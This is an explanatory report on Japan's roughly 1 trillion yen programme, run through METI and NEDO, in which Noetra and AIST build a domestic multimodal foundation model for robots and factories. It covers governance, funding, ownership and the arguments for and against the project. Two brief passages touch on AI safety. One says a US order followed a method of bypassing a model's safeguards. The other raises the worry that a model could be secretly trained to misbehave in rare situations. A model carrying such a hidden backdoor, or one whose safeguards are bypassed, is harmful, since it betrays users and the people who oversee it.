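# Japan's 1 Trillion Yen for Noetra, the SoftBank-Backed Developer of a Domestic AI Model

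## What did Japan's industry ministry decide on June 30, 2026?

On June 30, 2026, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced that Noetra, a new company, and AIST, a national research institute, will develop a Japanese AI model for robots and factories. METI will provide 387.3 billion yen for the project, as Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* reported that day. Asia Times puts the sum at $2.4 billion and says it is for the current fiscal year, which ends on March 31, 2027. The government expects to spend about 1 trillion yen ($6.1 billion) over five years. Noetra's founders are the telecommunications operator SoftBank Corp., Sony, NEC and Honda. METI calls the project the FRONTia Project. Preferred Networks' *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026) translates its formal title as "Project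 for Developing Multimodal Foundation Model Toward AI Robots and Physical AI".

The minister, Ryosei Akazawa, announced the selection at a press conference while presenting the ministry's revised AI Robotics Strategy, which aims for about 10 million robots by 2040. He said that Noetra and AIST had "just been selected as project leaders", according to the ministry's translation, METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026). He named no sum and left the details to officials. He said more about data, arguing that Japan should compete where it has accumulated records that others lack, and he listed care for older people, disaster response, manufacturing sites and the decommissioning of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station.

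A journalist then asked whether a model developed exclusively in Japan might look less competitive than American or Chinese ones, and whether the government was thinking of exporting it. Akazawa said that Noetra would develop and provide the model, and that AIST would do supporting research with institutions abroad, including ones in the United States, Canada, France and the United Kingdom. He said AI developers and users in Japan would have wide access to the result, and some of them might use it in business overseas. He did not address how the model would compare with American or Chinese ones.

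NEDO, the state agency that ran the competition for the project, published a list of planned contractors, *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」実施予定先一覧*. The list has only one entry, which gives the project's name, the title of the winning proposal, and the two contractors, Noetra and AIST. Asia Times translates the proposal's title as "Research and Development of Physical AI Foundation Technologies for Real-World Native Applications". The entry also includes Noetra's former name, Japan AI Foundation Model Development.

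### Who decides, who contracts and who does the work

METI makes industrial policy and set up the project. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO) is the research and development agency that awards contracts to carry out such policy. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) does its own research and has ties to METI.

METI announced the result, but NEDO formally chose Noetra and AIST. Under NEDO's guidelines for applicants, *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), a committee of outside experts was to review the proposals, and NEDO's own contract committee was then to consider the outcome before the final decision. NEDO also signs the contract.

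METI influences the project by helping to shape its goals. Under NEDO's basic plan of March 2026, *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, METI organises a governing board, and NEDO sets and revises the project's goals based on the board's conclusions. A NEDO employee manages the day-to-day work. Every year, NEDO convenes outside experts for a stage-gate review, in which they test the model's performance, look at what developers elsewhere have achieved, and judge whether the project should continue.

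The work is divided into a development track and an exploratory track, according to GENIAC's *Event Report* (2026) on a July 17 workshop. GENIAC is METI and NEDO's existing support programme for AI developers. Noetra leads the development track, building the model and providing it to users. AIST leads the exploratory track. NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, a one-page summary of the winning proposal, describes this track as early research on theory, component techniques and model architecture, carried out with research institutions in Japan and abroad.

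NEDO required each applicant to bid for both tracks. It argued in the guidelines that AI changes too fast for any one company, or a group of Japanese companies, to keep up on its own, so the model's builders need an ongoing link to research abroad.

SoftBank Corp. is involved in this chain only through Noetra, as a founder and shareholder. Jiji Press reported that engineers from SoftBank Corp. and Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, will join the project. SoftBank Corp. is a different company from its parent, the investment company SoftBank Group.

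### The basic terms, in one factory

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to particular tasks. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the data. After training, the weights are effectively the product. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers and train it further on their own records. A customer who only sends questions to a model on a foreign company's servers cannot do this to the same extent, which is why the project's papers mention the weights so often. NEDO expects their release within Japan to begin before the project ends.

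A multimodal model can process several kinds of data, such as text, images, video and sound. Physical AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles or factory equipment.

In a factory that mills metal parts, an experienced machinist could notice early that a cutting tool is wearing down from a change in the sound, a slight roughness on the surface of the part, or a tremor in the machine. A model that handles only text can answer questions about the maintenance manual, but it can't use any of those signs. A multimodal model can take in the manual, the camera picture and the sound together. A maker of machine tools could obtain the weights of such a model and train it further on recordings from many milling machines, producing a model for one sector. The factory could then adapt that model with its own field data, which is recorded where the work is done and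 might include vibration readings and the history of worn tools. The model becomes physical AI when its output moves something, such as when it slows the spindle or makes a robot arm change the tool before it spoils a part.

METI's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026), an April 13 paper on how to check the project's effects, presents the same sequence as a stack of layers. Computing infrastructure is at the bottom, followed by the multimodal foundation model, models for particular sectors, models for single companies, and applications at the top. Data from each industry go into the sector models, and a company's private data go into that company's model.

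METI wants Japan to hold a lasting leading position in combining AI with machines. Officials had already linked this goal to multimodal models in February, at a briefing for a separate competition on robot models. In the slides, NEDO's *公募説明会* (2026), they listed autonomous factory control, robot control and self-driving vehicles as uses of physical AI, and argued that its developers need models that go beyond language. The robot maker FANUC, which has since bought shares in Noetra, describes physical AI in similar terms in *Investment in Noetra Corp. to Support the Development of a Japan-Developed Multimodal* (2026), saying that it "integrates intelligence with real-world actions".

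The state has therefore ordered the shared layer near the bottom. In the basic plan, NEDO describes the model as a base on which companies can develop their own models. Even with a good foundation model, the imaginary factory would still need somebody to collect the vibration readings, adapt the model, connect it to the machines and make sure the robot arm is safe to stand next to.

### SoftBank, the money and the "two teams"

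The recipient is Noetra, jointly with AIST, though much of the English-language coverage shortened the story to a payment to SoftBank. News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others* did so in its headline, but the article names the company (as "Noetora", an occasional variant spelling). Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*, wrote of a consortium "headed by SoftBank". The shorthand has some basis, since Noetra's president is also a senior executive at SoftBank Corp. But SoftBank Corp. was one of four founders with stakes of more than 10 percent each, as Jiji Press' *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI* reported in April, and NEDO's list of contractors does not include it.

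Reports also tend to leave AIST out when describing the funding. Asia Times describes the whole 387.3 billion yen as going to Noetra, while Jiji Press gives that figure for the project. Jiji's wording is safer because AIST is also a contractor and will have its own costs. Neither report gives a split between Noetra and AIST.

No money was paid on June 30 either. In the Japanese heading of its list, NEDO calls Noetra and AIST the *planned* contractors, and in its guidelines it scheduled the contract signing for late August. Before signing, the agency could still change the research plan or reduce the budget. The first contract was to run only to the end of March 2028, three years before the project's end, and the guidelines allow for cuts, increases or a complete stop before or after that date.

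METI announced the 387.3 billion yen for a budget year already under way, whereas the 1 trillion yen is an expected total across five budgets, four of which lay in the future. NEDO set no five-year total in its guidelines and asked applicants for their own provisional figures. The Next Web's *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan* describes up to 1 trillion yen as "promised", which is too strong. Chen's report that further funding depends on progress is closer to the terms. If the total does reach 1 trillion yen, the first year will account for nearly two fifths of it.

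*Japan launches advanced AI model project for physical AI* (2026), published on July 1 by the regulatory news service MLex, incorrectly summarised the ministry's statement as the selection of "two research teams", one of them under AIST with Noetra taking part. NEDO's list has a single project with two joint contractors, and the agency refused partial bids, so two separate teams could not have won one track each. The misunderstanding probably came from the two tracks.

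### From the first reports to the launch

The press reported the expected total and the likely applicant three months before NEDO invited proposals. The first-year amount grew from around 300 billion yen in the December reports to the 387.3 billion yen that METI announced in June.

- December 21, 2025: Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 1-T.-Yen Aid for Domestic AI Development* reveals the government's plan to spend around 1 trillion yen over five years. More than ten Japanese companies, SoftBank Corp. among them, are to invest in a new company in the spring, and Jiji expects that company to apply for the money.
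- March 24, 2026: NEDO opens the call for proposals. It holds an online briefing for applicants a week later.
- April 12, 2026: Jiji Press, citing informed sources, reports that SoftBank Corp., NEC, Sony and Honda have set up the company and that it plans to apply. Other firms are still negotiating over smaller stakes.
- April 22, 2026: The call closes at noon, ten days after that report.
- June 30, 2026: Akazawa announces the selection of Noetra and AIST. The announcement by Preferred Networks that it will take part bears the date June 16 but refers to the selection as already made, so the date is probably a slip for July 16.
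- July 16, 2026: The government launches the FRONTia Project in public at a Tokyo hotel. According to GENIAC's *Event Report* (2026) on the occasion, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi tells the audience by video that the building of foundation models for physical AI "begins today", and Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip company Nvidia, gives a speech. Noetra and its four founding companies announce the start of full-scale research and development, by now with 44 companies and organisations as investors.

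## Why does Japan want its own AI model for robots and factories?

Some of the Japanese government's reasons for the project are reasons to depend less on foreign AI, and some are reasons to invest in robots. Only a few are reasons to train a new foundation model in Japan, the expensive part. Most of the government's reasons appear in NEDO's basic plan, where the agency also explains why the state should pay. A globally competitive model takes a large number of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and NEDO doubted that any private Japanese company could afford the initial investment alone.

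### Foreign suppliers could cut off access

NEDO warned in the plan that foreign governments could sway the market for general-purpose models by applying their trade controls outside their own borders. Hironobu Tamba, Noetra's president, has said that if an AI controls a production line and a change in foreign law or international affairs suddenly restricts its use, "the factory's lines could be shut down". Asia Times quoted this warning in its report on Noetra, but Tamba gave it before the company existed, in *Interview with Head of Homegrown Generative AI Development*, part of SoftBank Corp.'s 2025 integrated report. He was then president of SB Intuitions, which develops Japanese language models for SoftBank Corp., and was explaining to investors why customers would want such a model.

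The Daiwa Institute of Research (2025), a Japanese think tank, had a similar worry about the state's use of AI. It wrote that national security could be threatened if a service stopped or access to data was restricted during an emergency or an international dispute. It added that Sakura Internet was the only Japanese company among the suppliers of the government's shared cloud.

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the American AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic turned both models off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls, and the law firm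 Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known time the US had used these powers in this way. Access returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Both models were still unavailable when Akazawa announced Noetra's selection on June 30, though the Japanese government had planned the project long before the order.

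The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood the reason to be a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Nothing in Anthropic's account connects the dispute with Japan. Japanese customers still lost the two models within hours, despite their country's alliance with the United States.

The case supports the first half of Tamba's warning, that access can end suddenly for reasons a customer can't influence, but it offers less support for the second half. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, and customers could also switch to other developers. Neither Anthropic nor Fortune reported that a production line had stopped.

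However, switching models is harder in a factory than in an office. Engineers in the milling factory described earlier would have tested one model with one machine, and they would need to repeat those tests before letting a replacement move the robot arm. A 19-day interruption could be costly there. But a careful engineer would avoid controlling a machine through a distant server anyway, because an ordinary network failure would also stop the line. The usual solution is a model that runs on site, and it doesn't have to be Japanese.

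The concern has since become a security policy issue. In August, experts advising the Japanese government raised the risks that foreign AI services could be suspended and that data could be extracted, according to *Japan Assesses Risks of Relying on Foreign AI for National Security* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's AI incident monitor.

Japan has also recently faced supply cut-offs that a domestic model would not prevent. On June 29, China added 20 Japanese companies and organisations to its export control list, barring them from receiving dual-use goods, including rare earths. When a journalist asked about the decision at the press conference the next day, Akazawa said that Chinese controls had already affected Japanese companies through late permits and long customs inspections, according to METI's translation. Many robot motors contain rare-earth magnets. Chang (2026) points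 out in *繞著地球看AI* that the model will depend on Nvidia chips. Japan would therefore exchange a foreign supplier of models for a foreign supplier of hardware. This would still have some value, because chips that Noetra already owns would keep working after an export ban, whereas a remote service might not.

### The digital deficit

Japan pays other countries more for digital services than it receives from them. This gap, known as the digital deficit, was 6.7 trillion yen in 2025, slightly less than in 2024, according to Kugo's (2026) analysis for the Institute for International Monetary Affairs in Tokyo, *国際収支統計が映す近年の日本経済の特徴*.

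In the November 2025 presentation *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて* (Akimoto, 2025), a METI official warned of a deficit of about 10 trillion yen by 2030, more than the 6.9 trillion yen that Japan spent on imported crude oil in 2021. The ministry had assumed that the deficit would keep growing as it did from fiscal 2020 to 2023. Kugo finds that this growth has paused, partly because Japan's own sales of telecommunications, computer and information services abroad rose to 2.2 trillion yen in 2025. One better year doesn't disprove the forecast, but it makes the assumption of steady growth less reliable.

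More importantly, AI accounts for only part of the deficit. Kugo attributes 2.5 trillion yen to professional and management consulting, a category in which Akimoto includes online advertising space. Another 2.4 trillion yen comes from telecommunications, computer and information services, which include foreign software and cloud computing. Akimoto also lists licence fees for video and music. A model for robots would not replace a foreign advertising platform or streaming service. It might reduce Japan's future payments for foreign AI, but Akimoto doesn't estimate by how much.

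Building the model also means buying chips abroad. Chips count as goods, so these purchases would add to Japan's import bill but not to its digital deficit. Kugo notes that purchases of AI-related investment goods already helped push up real imports in 2025.

In the SoftBank interview, Tamba recalled that Japanese mobile operators once ran their own content platforms but lost that position to global smartphone systems and app stores. He fears the same will happen with AI. This is a reasonable case for owning a platform, but the government makes little use of the deficit when it discusses robots. Its growth strategy of July 21, 2026, *日本成長戦略*, links the deficit to AI for particular sectors, such as finance and drug discovery. For physical AI, it cites labour shortages, industrial competitiveness and economic security.

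### Protecting field data

NEDO expects physical AI to take in large amounts of Japanese industrial data. It wants a domestic model so that companies can protect their field data and count on being able to use the model in future. Recordings of tool wear or robot movements, for example, can reveal how a company makes its products. Even large Japanese companies increasingly rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or the Chinese company Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer*.

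Yet where a model runs matters more for secrecy than where it was trained. "Sovereign AI" is AI that a country can develop, run and control without depending on foreign suppliers. Tamba says it requires control over technology, including what data a model learns from, as well as separate control over customers' data, which SoftBank Corp. would keep in data centres in Japan. He also lists domestic operators and Japanese law as requirements. A company could meet the customer-data requirement with a foreign model if it had the weights and ran them on servers in Japan.

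A Japanese model would not automatically keep a company's data safe from other Japanese companies. Asia Times notes that Noetra will have to combine industrial data without compromising its members' trade secrets. Some of those members compete with one another, so the safety of their data will depend largely on the project's data rules.

### Who decides how much energy Japanese AI uses?

Japan produces little of its own energy, so NEDO considers saving electricity more urgent there than in other countries. Japanese developers of specialised models often start from a foreign foundation model and inherit its basic design, which affects how much computation each answer takes. NEDO fears that the efficiency of Japanese AI could come to depend on foreign companies' business strategies and on the industrial structure and energy supply of their home countries.

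A base model limits what later developers can do, but it doesn't determine how much energy they use. They can shrink a large model by distillation, in which the large "teacher" model generates training data for a smaller, cheaper "student". Tamba says that SB Intuitions did this with its own models, using one with 460 billion parameters (weights) to develop one with 70 billion. Companies can do the same with a foreign teacher if its licence allows it. Foreign developers also pay for electricity, so they have their own reason to save it.

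NEDO's plan contains no target for electricity use, which is surprising if energy efficiency is a main reason for the project. The agency proposes to measure the model by its knowledge, reasoning and ability to handle several kinds of data, and to judge wider effects from how companies use it and what they report. The budget may help explain why energy features so prominently. According to Akimoto's slides, much of Japan's support for AI and chips comes from a special account for energy policy, while some support that does not improve energy efficiency comes from elsewhere.

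### Japan's robots and factory data

The government's most positive argument, made in its growth strategy, is that Japan can build on its industrial robots and its data from manufacturing, medicine and logistics. At the project's launch, Akazawa took his argument about data further, saying that even Japan's ageing population and frequent disasters could become advantages. In remarks that GENIAC published, he added that workers at the damaged Fukushima Daiichi plant must adapt sensors and cameras to high radiation, and that the records they collect are valuable in themselves. It is less clear how much those records would help robots in warehouses.

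Another reason is a projected labor shortage at home. Akimoto cites an estimate that Japan will be short of about 2 million workers by 2040, a gap that AI, robots and retraining could fill. Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs the government's expert committee on AI strategy, called physical AI "truly a battle we cannot afford to lose" at the July event. He acknowledged that Japan still struggles to compete with the world's most advanced models.

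Officials are more cautious about the data when they speak to specialists. Akimoto's slides describe data for physical AI as overwhelmingly insufficient and warn that American and Chinese developers are gathering private collections. Another METI official told a seminar in March 2026 that field data is unstructured and hard to use as it stands, according to the organiser's report, JIPDEC's *令和 8 年度 経済産業省デジタル関連施策について* (2026). He said companies need to cooperate across firms and industries because each can prepare only a limited amount of data alone.

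Japan's leadership in conventional industrial robots may not carry over to newer machines. In a July 2026 lecture, the Cabinet Office (2026) presented nine humanoid robots, five from American companies, three from Chinese companies and one from a Norwegian company. None was Japanese, though the selection was illustrative and not a market ranking. The Cabinet Office also noted that large amounts of real-world data are hard to collect, and pointed to Nvidia's Cosmos platform, which developers use to train physical AI in virtual environments. If simulated data becomes a good substitute for factory recordings, Japan's advantage will shrink.

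Companies still have to turn this potential advantage into usable data. It is a better reason to invest in robots and data collection than to train a foundation model from scratch, because Japanese developers could use the same data with a foreign model.

### Could Japan adapt open-weight models instead?

The most serious objection to the project is that a good open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download subject to its licence, would meet most of the concerns about supply, payments, secrecy and energy without Japan having to spend 1 trillion yen. A Japanese manufacturer could keep such a model on its own servers and train it further on its field data. The foreign developer could not recall the copy or see the data. The manufacturer would pay no fee for each use, and could compress the model to save electricity.

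The June order did not affect this option. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because customers used them as a service. It could not have disabled a model on a customer's own computer in the same way.

Supporters of a domestic model can cite Tamba's argument that if Japan depends on foreign "teachers", a change in licences or regulations could suddenly take away its freedom to develop new models. For weights that a company already has, the risk from licences depends on their wording. The Apache 2.0 licence, which Alibaba has used for many of its Qwen models, grants irrevocable rights. Other licences are narrower, and some restrict the use of a model's output to train another model, which would affect distillation. Companies can reduce the licence risk by choosing models carefully, but a government could still outlaw the use of a downloaded model, even though it could not switch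 the model off.

Future versions are a bigger problem, because a foreign developer that publishes its weights today may keep the next model private, or its government may forbid publication. The old copy would still work, and it might be good enough for years in a factory that only needs to detect worn tools. But a company that sells advanced robots would find it harder to compete if it had to rely on an ageing model. Japan would then need people who know how to train a replacement, and it can't acquire that experience by downloading weights. Having several open-weight developers in different countries lowers the risk of losing access to new models, but doesn't remove it.

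The third reply concerns training data, which developers often don't publish in full when they release a model's weights. A Japanese user may not know whether the data included copyrighted material, or whether someone deliberately trained the model to behave badly in rare situations. Tests can reveal some faults, but they can't cover every situation. Tamba therefore counts control over training data as part of technological sovereignty. This control matters most in defence, policing and safety-critical machinery, and less for a model that sorts parcels under supervision. Building the model in Japan would not be enough to provide it, since users would still depend on what Noetra disclosed.

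In the SoftBank interview, Tamba recommended Japanese models for confidential work but called foreign models a valid choice for tasks such as summarising general information. He also said that SoftBank employees, who were used to ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini, had at first given "tough" feedback on SB Intuitions' model. When the interviewer asked about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had built strong models with less money, Tamba answered that its training methods still required a powerful base model and large computers. That is a good argument for having access to a strong base model, but it doesn't establish that the model must be Japanese.

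The replies make a reasonable case for Japan to keep the ability to train large models, but they don't show that most factories need such a model or that 1 trillion yen is the right price for that ability. It would be cheaper to train existing open-weight models further while building up Japanese expertise. The Daiwa Institute expected open models to make domestic development easier by spreading technical knowledge.

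### From GENIAC to the AI Robotics Strategy

Japan already supported AI developers through GENIAC, a programme that has run since February 2024 and mainly subsidises the computing power they need. Early support covered computing on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. The programme later also paid for data preparation and let developers choose any computing provider.

By November 2025, GENIAC had selected 53 projects in three rounds. Akimoto reports that one participant trained a 100-billion-parameter model from scratch that surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese. That was real progress for a young programme, although GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and OpenAI has since released much stronger models. Other participants worked on self-driving, drug discovery, customer support and simultaneous interpretation. In a separate strand for data, SoftBank Corp. gathered call-centre speech, the AI Robot Association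 (AIRoA) recorded robot movements, and Preferred Networks collected 3D data on cities and buildings. GENIAC gave Japanese companies experience with training models and preparing data, but Matsuo's remarks make clear that it did not close the gap with the leading developers.

The AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted on December 23, 2025, gave this work a wider political purpose. NEDO cites the plan mainly for its commitment to energy-efficient foundation models, which the cabinet presented as a way to make Japan a leader in new technology and to cut emissions. Chang reports that the government decided on a revision on July 10, 2026, after Noetra's selection, that centres on domestic AI and national AI infrastructure.

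The AI Robotics Strategy is more specific. Ministries drew it up in March 2026 and changed parts of it in May. The official summary, *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (2026), has two main targets for 2040:

- Japan is to introduce about 10 million AI robots at home, across 18 areas of work.
- Japanese suppliers are to win more than 30 percent of a world market that the government expects to reach 60 trillion yen, for sales of about 20 trillion yen.

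An April version, METI's *AIロボティクス戦略とロードマップについて* (2026), listed 16 areas, including manufacturing, shipbuilding, logistics, nursing care, farming, policing and defence. The revision added medicine and a combined area for food service and food manufacturing. The government wants to begin with simpler jobs that many sectors share, such as inspection, carrying goods, cleaning, loading pallets and welding. It leaves work that needs dexterous fingers until about 2030 or later.

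Officials describe the strategy as a change from Japan's past practice of developing and testing a technology before promoting its use. The government now wants companies to put robots to work early and use data from them to improve the models, making the next robots more useful. This cycle is hard to start because companies have little reason to buy robots that don't yet work well. The state therefore plans to be an early and regular customer in disaster response, construction and defence, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*. Through GENIAC, it will also help pay for robots that developers build or buy to collect data.

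Noetra's model is one part of this programme. AIRoA is developing a separate foundation model for robots and expects to release an open-source test version around June 2027. The government hopes developers of robot models will be able to build on Noetra's more general model. It also expects the project to provide a technical basis for world models, which predict how a physical scene will change, for instance when a robot pushes a box.

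### Is the investment figure 80 trillion or 10.5 trillion yen?

At the July launch, Prime Minister Takaichi said the government expected 80 trillion yen of public and private investment in physical AI by fiscal 2040. Asia Times had reported 10.5 trillion yen for what appears to be the same investment. The figures almost certainly differ because Takaichi's explicitly included semiconductors.

Takaichi's figure of 80 trillion yen comes from a table in the Cabinet Office's *戦略17分野における「主要な製品・技術等」の官民投資ロードマップ（案） 参考資料*. The table lists 10.5 trillion yen for physical AI, especially robots, and 68.0 trillion yen for the semiconductors at the core of such systems. These add up to 78.5 trillion yen, and almost seven eighths of that is investment in chips.

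Both numbers are estimates of total spending by companies and the state, mostly within Japan, over the 15 years to fiscal 2040, rather than budgets. Officials asked major companies about their investment plans and added up the answers. Where companies had no clear plans, officials extrapolated from market growth. They estimated the state's share using fixed assumptions about how quickly each technology would mature. The Cabinet Office expects to revise the results. It does not specify whether the 10.5 trillion yen includes the money for Noetra and AIST. If it does, their expected 1 trillion yen would make up nearly a tenth of the total.

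## Who owns and runs Noetra, and what is SoftBank's part in it?

Noetra is a private company with 44 shareholders, and the ownership figures reported so far do not show that SoftBank Corp. controls it. But SoftBank Corp. has more ways to influence Noetra than most other shareholders, because it co-founded the company, supplies the president and some of the engineers, and has promised computing infrastructure. SoftBank Corp.'s parent, SoftBank Group, is also a major investor in OpenAI, whose products SoftBank sells to Japanese companies.

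### From four founders to 44 investors

The four founders, SoftBank Corp., NEC, Sony and Honda, each began with more than 10 percent of Noetra, Jiji Press reported in April. DIGITIMES Asia's *Japan forges physical AI alliance to challenge US and China* named five more investors: Nippon Steel, Kobe Steel, and the banks MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho. By July 16, Noetra had 44 investors, including the founders. Noetra and the founders listed 42 "major participating companies" in their joint announcement, with the four founders among them. The Next Web wrongly counted the founders in addition to the 44.

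The announcement doesn't give Noetra's capital, exact shareholdings or voting rights. If nobody's stake has changed much since April, the founders together own more than 40 percent, and the other 40 investors share less than 60 percent, an average of under 1.5 percent each. This fits *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026), an analysis by the market research firm IDC, which calls the companies' stakes "modest".

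The missing figures matter because, under Japanese company law, a simple majority of votes normally elects the directors, while a merger or a change to the company's articles takes two thirds. If every share carries one vote, the four founders acting together could block a merger, but SoftBank Corp. could not do so alone if it held, for example, 15 percent. Shareholders can also agree privately to let one of them nominate the president or veto certain decisions, and an outsider can't tell whether Noetra's have done so.

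Neither METI nor NEDO is among the 42 named investors. The state therefore seems to have no vote at shareholders' meetings, although it is funding the project. Its control comes from NEDO's contract and the yearly stage gate.

The founders' roles have become less distinct since the spring. SiliconANGLE's *Japanese tech giants launch joint venture targeting physical AI for robots* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reported that SoftBank and NEC would develop the AI and that Honda would be the first to use it, in self-driving vehicles. Sony was reportedly interested in robotics and gaming hardware. In July the founders announced a single development organisation and described their aims more loosely. Sony's president mentioned entertainment and semiconductors, and Honda's president mentioned mobility and robotics. NEC wants to build specialised models on top of Noetra's.

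### Why would robot makers, banks and rival AI developers join?

The 42 named investors fall into six groups of similar size:

| Main business | Investors |
|---|---|
| Robots, machine tools and factory automation | DMG Mori, FANUC, Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Mitsubishi Electric, Okuma, OMRON, Yamazaki Mazak, Yaskawa Electric |
| Electronics and electrical equipment | Hitachi, Murata Manufacturing, Oki Electric, Sharp, Shimadzu, Sony, Tokyo Electron, Toshiba |
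| Telecommunications, IT and AI development | Fujitsu, KDDI Research, Matsuo Institute, NEC, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, Sakana AI, SoftBank Corp. |
| Steel, chemicals, medicines and printing | Asahi Kasei, Daiichi Sankyo, JFE Steel, Kobe Steel, Nippon Steel, TOPPAN |
| Banks and insurers | Mitsui Sumitomo Insurance, Mizuho Bank, MUFG Bank, Nippon Life, Sumitomo Life, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking |
| Vehicles, buildings, energy and logistics | Daikin, Daiwa House, Honda, JERA, Kajima, SG Holdings |

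Toyota and the telecommunications group NTT are not on the list. Toyota has an indirect link because it backs Preferred Networks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* (2026).

Robot makers have the most obvious use for Noetra's model, but investing in the company does not commit them to using it. FANUC wrote in *Investment in Noetra Corp* (2026) that the investment will deepen its understanding of developments in physical AI, but it did not promise to put Noetra's model into its robots. IDC reports that FANUC, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries committed in the same week to building on Cosmos and Isaac GR00T, two sets of open models from Nvidia. For them, a small stake in Noetra is probably an inexpensive way to follow the technology and keep a second option.

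The founders did not explain why banks and insurers are involved. These companies hold confidential records and probably want a capable model that they can run on their own computers. Noetra's first model is meant to reason and understand Japanese well, so it would be useful in a bank long before the later models could guide a robot. The banks may also want to support manufacturers that borrow from them.

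AI developers' reasons for helping a competitor are less obvious. One is cost, since NEDO doubted that any private Japanese company could pay for the necessary chips alone. Another is that Japanese developers know they are behind. In February, SoftBank Corp. acknowledged in its *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q3 FY2025* (2026) that current domestic models "lack competitiveness compared to overseas models". At the July launch, Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, said the company aimed to combine Japan's scattered AI research and offer the world a "third option" besides American and Chinese systems, according to *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 台灣產經新聞網.

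These developers may not need shares to get the model, because NEDO expects Noetra to release the weights within Japan. But taking part can give their engineers experience of training at a scale none of them could afford. They may also gain some say in what Noetra builds.

### The president, the technical leader and the borrowed engineers

Tamba came to Noetra from SB Intuitions, where he led the work on the language model Sarashina. Asia Times described him in July as a senior executive officer at SoftBank Corp. The Chinese technology site IT之家 also called him a SoftBank executive in *日企Noetra CEO直言：公司是日本AI突围最后的机会* (2026), its account of an interview he gave to Reuters. The Next Web wrote that he had left SoftBank, but he almost certainly held posts at both SoftBank and Noetra at the time. In the interview he said that Noetra had managed to gather the people who had been doing AI research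 and development in Japan, and that this might be "our last chance".

Daisuke Okanohara, co-founder and chief executive of Preferred Networks, leads the development of the model. In its misdated June 16 release, Preferred Networks announced his role and its own investment. Okanohara is also a technical director of AIST's exploratory track. According to GENIAC (2026), at the July 17 workshop he presented the development plan on behalf of Noetra's Development Strategy Office and one of AIST's five research areas as its director. His colleague Yoshihisa Ijiri also presented Noetra's development track and the research area for vision and 3D.

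This overlap should help research findings reach the model quickly, which is why NEDO wanted the two tracks together, but it also gives a few people a lot of influence over both the research and its use. Okanohara was still president of his own company, Preferred Networks, in September, when it announced a capital alliance with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in *三菱重工とPFN、資本業務提携契約を締結* (2026). Preferred Networks is therefore, like SoftBank Corp., an investor whose executive also holds a leading position at Noetra.

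Many of the engineers are on temporary loan from the founders, other investors, AIST and Preferred Networks. Preferred Networks is sending members of the team behind its language model PLaMo, including the team's leader, Daisuke Tanaka. SoftBank Corp. plans to assign people who developed Sarashina.

Ijiri told the workshop that the development track would have about 100 engineers and researchers in fiscal 2026. Noetra intends to recruit and train many of them before assigning them to departments. One of the four departments will develop language models, and another will develop "omnimodal" models, which handle text, images, video and sound together. The other two will work on world models and strategic research.

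Secondment lets Noetra start with some of the few people in Japan who have already trained large models, but their employers may want them back before the five years are over. Seconded engineers also have reason to consider what their employers want, so an investor can influence the model through its staff as well as its shares.

### Does SoftBank sell computing, land or power to Noetra?

SoftBank Corp. has promised to provide computing, but whether Noetra will pay for it, and how much, is not public. No sale of land or power is confirmed. Any payment would also depend on the period, because Noetra will use other companies' computers until its own system opens, which it expects in June 2028.

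For the first period, Noetra plans to use AI computers run by providers based in Japan, which it did not name in the joint announcement. SoftBank Corp. is an obvious candidate. Its president, Junichi Miyakawa, said in the announcement that the company would support Noetra by "providing AI infrastructure and other resources", and it already owned about 10,000 GPUs in November 2025, according to its *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing* from that month. "Providing" could mean selling at the market price, selling at a discount or lending for free.

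SoftBank Corp. should matter less as a supplier of computing from 2028. At its August briefing, the company said that Noetra's 27,500 Nvidia GPUs will go into government-owned infrastructure, while SoftBank Corp.'s data centres will "mainly" serve its own services (*Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q1 FY2026*, 2026). Noetra will therefore not rent these chips from SoftBank Corp.

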